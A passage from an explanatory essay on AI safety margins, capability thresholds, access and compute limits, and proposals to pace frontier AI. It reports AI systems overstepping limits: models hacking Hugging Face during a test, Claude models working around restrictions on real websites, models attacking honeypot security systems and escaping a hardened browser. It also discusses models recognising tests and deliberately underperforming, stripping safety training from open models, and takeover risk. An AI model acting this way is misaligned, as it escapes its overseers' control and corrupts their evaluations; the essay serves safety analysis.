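Some of these margins can shrink because of what competitors release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The reasoning is that releasing a dangerous model adds little danger if people can already use another one. Anthropic rejected this reasoning in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own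 acceptable.

### One threshold for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to all developers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they suggest expected yearly harm as the common unit. As in Murray and colleagues' models, this harm depends on the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm each successful attempt causes. They add up the expected harm across all types of attack, with and without AI, and take the difference, which they then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model.

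This approach would measure safeguard strength and model ability in the same unit, which current practice does not do. In its cyber example, unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Safeguards would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring that harm below $1 billion, a benchmark taken from a California law.

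The figures are only illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and the model leaves out how much AI helps defenders. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end of that range, the added harm would be about $14 billion, so the result for public access does not depend on the exact starting figure. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they would measure the normal pace of progress and look for models that break the trend.

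Their lowest cyber threshold is based on a model's success rate on The Last Ones, not on the dollar figures. The model has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). To allow for chance, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range of success rates consistent with the results. The model would need stronger safeguards if the lower end of that range were above zero.

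This makes the test easy for outsiders to check, but it is the opposite of a safety margin. The lower end of the confidence interval is above zero after one success, so a single completed attack triggers the rule. A model with no successes in ten attempts would pass, although its true success rate could be as high as about 31%. A cautious rule would use the upper end instead. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 5%, a model would have to fail about 72 times in a row.

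### How long does a margin last?

A bridge's safety margin can last for decades if the traffic stays the same, but AI abilities grow quickly. The nonprofit METR measures them by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

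A sixfold margin covers about 2.6 doublings, so at this pace it would last a little over nine months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was around seven months (METR, 2026), so the same margin would have lasted about 18 months. Anthropic measured its old buffer in effective compute, which nobody can convert exactly into METR's measure. Still, the comparison shows that a fixed margin can last half as long when progress speeds up.

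Measurement errors can shorten this time further. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 72 hours, six times the estimate. If the true time horizon was 66 hours, the model's successors would reach the threshold in about two weeks.

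The interval was so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Its later tests use harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

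A developer can combine these figures to see how large a margin it needs:

required factor = growth between tests × growth while adding safeguards × measurement error

Suppose a company tests its model every three months, needs two months to put stronger safeguards in place, and may underestimate the model's ability by a factor of 2.3. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests and 1.5 while the safeguards are put in place. The company then needs a safety margin of 1.8 × 1.5 × 2.3, or about 6. With six months between tests, it needs almost 11. A sixfold margin might therefore be just enough for a company that tests often and works quickly, but it would leave no room for a sudden jump in ability.

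Good forecasts would help, and the EU code requires companies to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier, but Cotra's experience shows how hard this is. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but her first forecast may have been closer than she thought in March, and a developer setting a margin then could not have known that.

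### From no successes to every run

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a jump in its results that no gradual trend would have predicted. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, the institute built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but both Astra models did in every completed run.

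GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Switching them off is the right way to measure the model's ability, but the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

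The apparent size of the jump also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the same two generations:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AI Security Institute) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
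| Evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |

The older model could nearly always complete Irregular's network test, so the newer model improved on it only slightly. On Zero Energy, the older model showed no sign of danger and the newer one succeeded completely. A safety margin based on either test alone would have been misleading. Both scores are now at their maximum, so neither test can show how much more capable the next model is.

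Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The word "hardened" appears in OpenAI's Critical threshold, so testers who use it differently could disagree about whether a model has reached that threshold.

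### Abilities that tests miss

A model may be able to do more than its tests show, a problem known as under-elicitation. Testers may give it too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also hide an ability, because the model may refuse a task that it could do if an attacker removed that training.

More computing time alone can reveal an ability. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a billion. A criminal group or a government could pay for the extra tokens if the target were valuable enough. Anterola and colleagues include a fixed token budget in their threshold, which makes results comparable but does not limit what an attacker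 can spend.

OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind similarly says that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder there than it does.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. The company built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Overestimates waste a developer's time and money but do not make a dangerous model look safe.

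A harder problem arises if a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. OpenAI's framework now includes this risk in its tiers for loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model can recognise a test if prompted and may deliberately do slightly worse when told to. At the second, it can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of tests, even when people monitor its written reasoning.

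A large enough safety factor can cover ordinary measurement error, because that error is as likely to affect one model as another. But a model that deliberately underperforms could score far below the threshold however capable it is, so multiplying its score by six would not help.

The same difficulty affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and left "honeypots", tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement if Astra did not recognise the trap, but if it did, it could have held back because it knew it was being tested.

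### Fixed numbers or flexible arguments?

Developers have good reasons to avoid a fixed margin. Tests become outdated quickly, and a number that suits one danger may be meaningless for another. Google DeepMind says that its judgements will often be partly subjective because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. A company that considers all the evidence can also notice a danger that its tests were not designed to find.

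A rule written in advance can turn out to be badly worded. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that "significantly help" experts make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 that, taken literally, this threshold described "many models already". It considered the literal reading a poor guide to the dangers it had in mind and expected to revise the wording. Following the wording exactly might have led to heavy restrictions with little benefit.

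The same case supports the critics. Anthropic wrote the threshold, but when models reached it as written, the company decided that it meant something else. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no fixed standard for checking its decision. Anterola and colleagues argue that when nobody can audit or compare thresholds, every company is under pressure to match the least cautious one.

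*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's measures against misuse sensible but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It treats misuse as less of a concern when people can reach a model only through a company's servers, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. Withdrawal would come too late if the first serious incident were a large one.

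Flexible arguments are more convincing if independent experts can examine them. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that they cannot see and that experts might interpret differently.

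A fixed number would be cruder, but outsiders could check it knowing only the threshold, the test and the result. A company could publish a minimum margin in advance and use flexible arguments only to widen it. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but the company could no longer argue for less than that minimum when a model came close to the threshold.

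## Can exposure to advanced AI be limited?

If a developer's tests badly underestimate a model, its safety margin may be gone before anyone notices. An exposure limit can still contain the harm because, regardless of the test results, it restricts who can use the model, what it can access or how much depends on it. Researchers and companies have also proposed limits on the computing power used for new models and on how fast companies build them.

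| Limit on | What it caps | A surprise it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The number of people who could misuse a model | A new way to trick the model into breaking its rules |
| Permissions | The computers, accounts and websites that a model can reach | A model that goes beyond its instructions |
| Reliance | The services that fail if a model fails | A hidden fault in every copy of a model |
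| Computing power | The scale of training or research | A training run that produces a far more capable model than expected |
| Pace | The number of new models in a given time | A dangerous flaw that takes weeks to find |

Limits on users, permissions and reliance restrict the harm an existing model can do. Limits on computing power and pace mostly slow the growth of the danger. A model within the permitted size could still cause a catastrophe if people gave it enough access.

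### Who may use a model

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model to attempt serious harm. If 100 million people can use the model, about 1,000 of them would try. If only 10,000 can use it, the expected number is 0.1, even if the company picked those people at random. The company can reduce the number of attackers this way without knowing what they would try or how they would get past its safeguards.

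Developers already restrict some uses to people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company exempt trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. In November 2026 the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

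*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access for the whole industry. The last column of the table refers to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Teaching people about AI with deliberately limited models | Anyone, even anonymously | Public |
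| Exploration | Research, business and software development | Mostly registered users, with stricter checks for more capable models | Public or restricted |
| Frontier | The most capable systems, for uses such as defence and finance | Vetted organisations, with every use on record | Not public |

A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a company could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid. A system with unproven safeguards could be placed one tier higher until its developer supplied evidence that they work. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access.

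The proposal still depends on tests. If testers miss a dangerous ability and put a model in the learning tier, anyone can download it and exposure is no longer limited. The frontier tier protects better against surprises because it restricts access to the whole model, including abilities that nobody has found yet.

Companies can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group. This gives little protection against problems that appear only after everyone has access. The small group may also not include the very unusual user who would cause serious harm.

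### What a model may reach

In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. Limits on outside users would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the test itself. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the hack also led to the surprising discovery that OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what was in effect a shared message board.

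In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

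Cutting off internet access during tests is an exposure limit. Without a connection, a model cannot submit a form on a government website, whether the cause would have been a vague instruction, a software bug or a goal that nobody knew it had. Anthropic could therefore impose the limit before it fully understood the behaviour. But tests without the internet are less like real use, so they may miss the behaviour that worried the company.

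Permission limits have two weaknesses that a cap on explosives does not. People can close only the routes they know about, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the message board. Models can also attack the barrier, as OpenAI's Astra did when it broke out of a hardened browser. A software restriction is therefore a safety margin rather than a cap, because it holds only as long as the barrier can withstand the model's attacks. Physically disconnecting a computer comes closer to a cap.

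Permissions also cover how much a model may do without asking. Toh and Jain describe five levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: it only answers prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools, and a person confirms each use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans with several steps, and people check its progress.
- Level 3: it works for long periods with authority to act on its own.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start other AI agents or change how it runs.

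With a limit at level 2, a mistake can continue only until the next check. This protects people well if the checks are frequent and the reviewer understands what the model has done, but much less if the model takes thousands of actions between checks.

Governments have made little progress on such limits. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting permissions and controlling deployment. The assessment covers national arrangements, so it does not show how carefully companies restrict their own models.

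### How much depends on a model

If ten hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, a hidden fault in it can affect all of them on the same day, whereas a fault in one of ten different systems would affect only one hospital. A regulator could limit this danger by capping the share of a country's prescriptions that any one model checks, for example at a quarter, just as banking rules limit loans to one borrower. But the cap would do little if several products with different names ran on the same underlying model.

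One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal secretly. A company could therefore stay below the threshold by relying on a model less, even if it could not make the model less capable.

Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies. A model that does much of the research there might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. The company recommends dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can do in them and reviewing the code that models write, so that no model has too many chances for sabotage.

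The World Internet Conference recommends that people keep the ability to take over from an AI system, reduce what it does, return to an earlier version or shut it down wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. These options disappear if nobody maintains them. A hospital that has replaced the pharmacists who checked prescriptions with a model can switch the model off, but it may have no safe way to carry on without it.

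### How much computing power goes into new models

Existing rules impose extra duties above certain levels of computing power but do not cap it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports for training runs above 10²⁶.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose a binding agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The countries do not trust each other, so verification is a key part of the plan.

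The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure in advance than the model's abilities, but a fixed cap on computing power weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a company could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start. Restricting research as well as training would make the cap weaken more slowly.

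Other proposals limit how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies should use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the safety research, so a company that secretly used this research to improve its models would share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with wide access to the companies would check the figures.

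Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a looser cap. From January 2027, companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, compared with 64% in the paper's example of a company's current spending. They estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

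A percentage cap also allows more research as a company's computing power grows. Suppose a 15% cap forces a company with 100 units of computing power to cut its capabilities research from 64 units to 15. Once the company has about 427 units, the cap allows 64 units of capabilities research again. If its computing power doubled every nine months, that would take about 19 months.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, but less than other limits would. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements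 from later stages of training. Developers could also cheat, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

### The pacing debate

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI at some point, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

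The AI Futures Project drew up its proposal for the United States within about a week of the statement and called it tentative. Besides the shares of computing power, it contains three other options:

- The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Companies could use AI for AI research only if its training had finished some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
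- Outside assessors could estimate the danger that each company creates, and the government could set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The last option, like a bank's value-at-risk limit, caps only an estimate of the danger. It also allows a high total risk, about 42% if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months. The group chose this level because it thought that full-speed development might carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

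A nine-month wait gives people time to find a flaw in a model before that model can influence the next one, and it does not require anyone to estimate a probability. Like quarantine, it fails if the flaw takes longer than the wait to appear.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports slower progress. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

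Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

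As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

### How much time would these steps gain?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and believes it is slightly too low. The main assumption is that Anthropic stops only pretraining and continues its research. A training run that starts in January can then use everything researchers have learned since November, so the new model recovers most of the lost time.

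Waiting periods appear to gain more time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The other figures in the table are Lifland's.

| Delay in reaching | 14-day wait | 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
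| AI that can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates assume that companies keep the waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress. For the 60–90-day wait, Lifland also assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The gains are modest because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and none of these waits would add nearly that much time.

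All the figures come from a single model of AI progress, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The ranking is more convincing than the numbers because a delay to one training run happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new AI model.

The 2-to-3-day estimate also leaves out the improvement in security that Anthropic mainly wanted from the delay. If six weeks of extra security work prevented a theft of the model's weights, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. There is no public evidence yet on how much security has improved.

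Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate. The delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely slowing the field as a whole.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in his view Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger is a single edge nobody can see, but slowing slightly is more useful if drivers get some warning and need time to react. Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about which situation is closer to the truth.

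### The problem of pausing alone

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

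A pause by a careful company makes the world more dangerous only if other companies become more careless as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and two careless ones have a 3% chance each. The total risk is about 7%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. If the pause also raises the risk from each careless company to 4%, the total rises to about 8%.

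The dispute is therefore about how a leading company affects the others. Amodei believes that Anthropic makes its competitors safer, because they copy its good practices when those practices attract talented staff. But he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence and the resulting safety practices are, in his view, far too weak.

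A pause by the leading AI developers may also slow those behind them, at least for a while. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use methods that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. This dependence weakens the collective-action argument but does not refute it, since a competitor with its own strong research would slow down much less.

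Anthropic fears that if a careful company paused alone, its rivals would make the world more dangerous, but it says this situation "has not yet arisen". The company has kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. These could break a deadlock if outsiders could verify what each company does. Otherwise, every company can wait for the others to go first.

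In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A promise that holds only when competitors make the same promise is weakest in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

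The six-week delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company took it alone. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, whereas the old policy would have barred it from continuing if the risk was unacceptable.

### Binding limits

The collective-action argument also supports rules that cover every company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a system like the one that regulates aviation safety. Outside experts would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. His November proposal would extend the government's authority to training and internal use.

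Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's more ambitious plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

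They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. If a year or two is enough, the United States might gain most of that time without an agreement. Lifland thinks that safety requires many years, far more than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably the only way to get them.

Binding limits have their own dangers. A government could use vague safety standards to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers caps on computing power safer in this respect, because they apply equally to everyone and an auditor can check compliance against a number. Countries could also hide data centres from inspectors.

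An international limit might make a later failure worse. If companies kept buying chips during a slowdown and the agreement then collapsed, they could put all that computing power into AI research at once. A limit on how companies use their chips is therefore safer if countries also control how many they accumulate.

### Which decisions can people reverse?

A developer that finds out it was wrong can undo some decisions much more easily than others.

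| Decision | Can the developer reverse it? | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Letting people use a model on its servers | Yes, immediately | What users have already learned or done |
| Giving a model internet access | Yes, if it still controls the model | The model's past actions |
| Relying on a model for important work | Slowly | Skills and staff lost in the meantime |
| Training a more capable model | Partly, by deleting it | Stolen copies and the knowledge of how to build it |
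| Publishing a model's weights | No | Every copy that people have downloaded |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing power. Another team needed only about 100 examples to undo the safety training of open models. A company's tests before it publishes a model therefore show little about the altered versions that people may use later.

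Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through a service that lets customers adjust it. But the company running such a service can detect the attack and cut off access.

Publishing a model's weights lets people run it privately, adapt it to neglected languages, check it independently and avoid depending on a few large companies. Toh and Jain want to keep these benefits for less capable models, where the worst possible misuse is limited. A developer that withholds the weights of its most capable models can still publish them later, though this delays the benefits.

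A company's limits on who can use its model protect people only until another company publishes a comparable one. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer caught up in that time and published its model, the American company's limits would have delayed public access to such a model by less than a year.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting AI models with published weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and act if they became more dangerous. Such action could stop new releases but not recall the copies people already had.

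## Are buffers worth what they cost?

Suppose lifeboats for Hansson's unsinkable ship cost $10 million, and a road safety programme saves one life for every $1 million. Spending the $10 million on road safety would save ten people, while the lifeboats, on the analysts' figures, would save an average of one hundredth of a life. The analysts' estimate would have to be 1,000 times too low for the lifeboats to do as much good.

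People who defend a buffer need some reason to think that a mistake in the analysis could be large enough, or the loss bad enough, to justify the price. The possibility of a mistake is not enough, because every analysis might be flawed, and a country that bought protection against every possible flaw would soon run out of money.

### The cost of delaying advanced AI

Some buffers take time as well as money. The pauses and waiting periods that people have proposed for AI would postpone its benefits. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, delaying it by a year would allow up to 62 million of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

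His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately increases average life expectancy when

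(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33% if success adds only 20 years to people's lives. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's equations give a limit of 44% for the 1,400-year case and 15% for the 20-year case.

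The calculation also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Allowing for this aversion to risk makes his models somewhat more cautious.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's other models allow people to wait while research makes it safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

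(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. The table shows how the waiting time changes with the assumptions. The first two values are Bostrom's, and the rest follow from the same reasoning.

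| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% | 8 months |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 2.6 years |
| Today's actual death rate | 6% | about 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 0.9% | 29 years |

The third row corrects for a simplification. To give people 40 more years on average, the basic model assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying every year. But 62 million deaths among 8 billion people is only about 0.8% a year, because most people are not yet old. The basic model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. (The wait would be slightly shorter than 11 years, since the death rate would rise as these people aged.)

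Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, whereas the last row is for someone who aims to preserve humanity and all its future generations. Under that aim, deaths from ageing are no longer a reason against waiting, because humanity survives them. The remaining reason is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, which is 0.1% a year in the table.

Even someone with this aim might accept a substantial risk if waiting did little to reduce it. If the risk from AI fell by only 2% a year, the launch risk in the last row would be almost 5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and warned that even larger risks would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival.

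Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. This favours a late pause over an early one, but only if developers can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI failed to do so in the Hugging Face hack.

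Old or ill people would gain most from speed, since they are the least likely to survive a delay. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit calculations like these assume that the average loss is finite and that somebody can estimate it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that this assumption can fail when the harm has no known limit, a result Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem".

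The theorem relies on the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. A buffer against a catastrophe is like insurance that pays out when people have lost nearly everything and each dollar saved is extremely valuable. To decide how much to pay for the buffer today, an economist multiplies the value of a dollar saved in each size of catastrophe by the probability of that catastrophe, then adds up the results.

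The probabilities have fat tails because nobody knows the scale of the harm. Climate scientists, for example, have to estimate from limited data how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Even if the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution, an analyst estimating its standard deviation must allow for the chance that it is much larger than it seems. Averaging over all the possible standard deviations produces a distribution with a power-law tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

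A simplified example shows why the total has no limit. Suppose that each time people's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable, and that the chance of at least *n* halvings is 1 ÷ *n*³.

| Halvings of consumption | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
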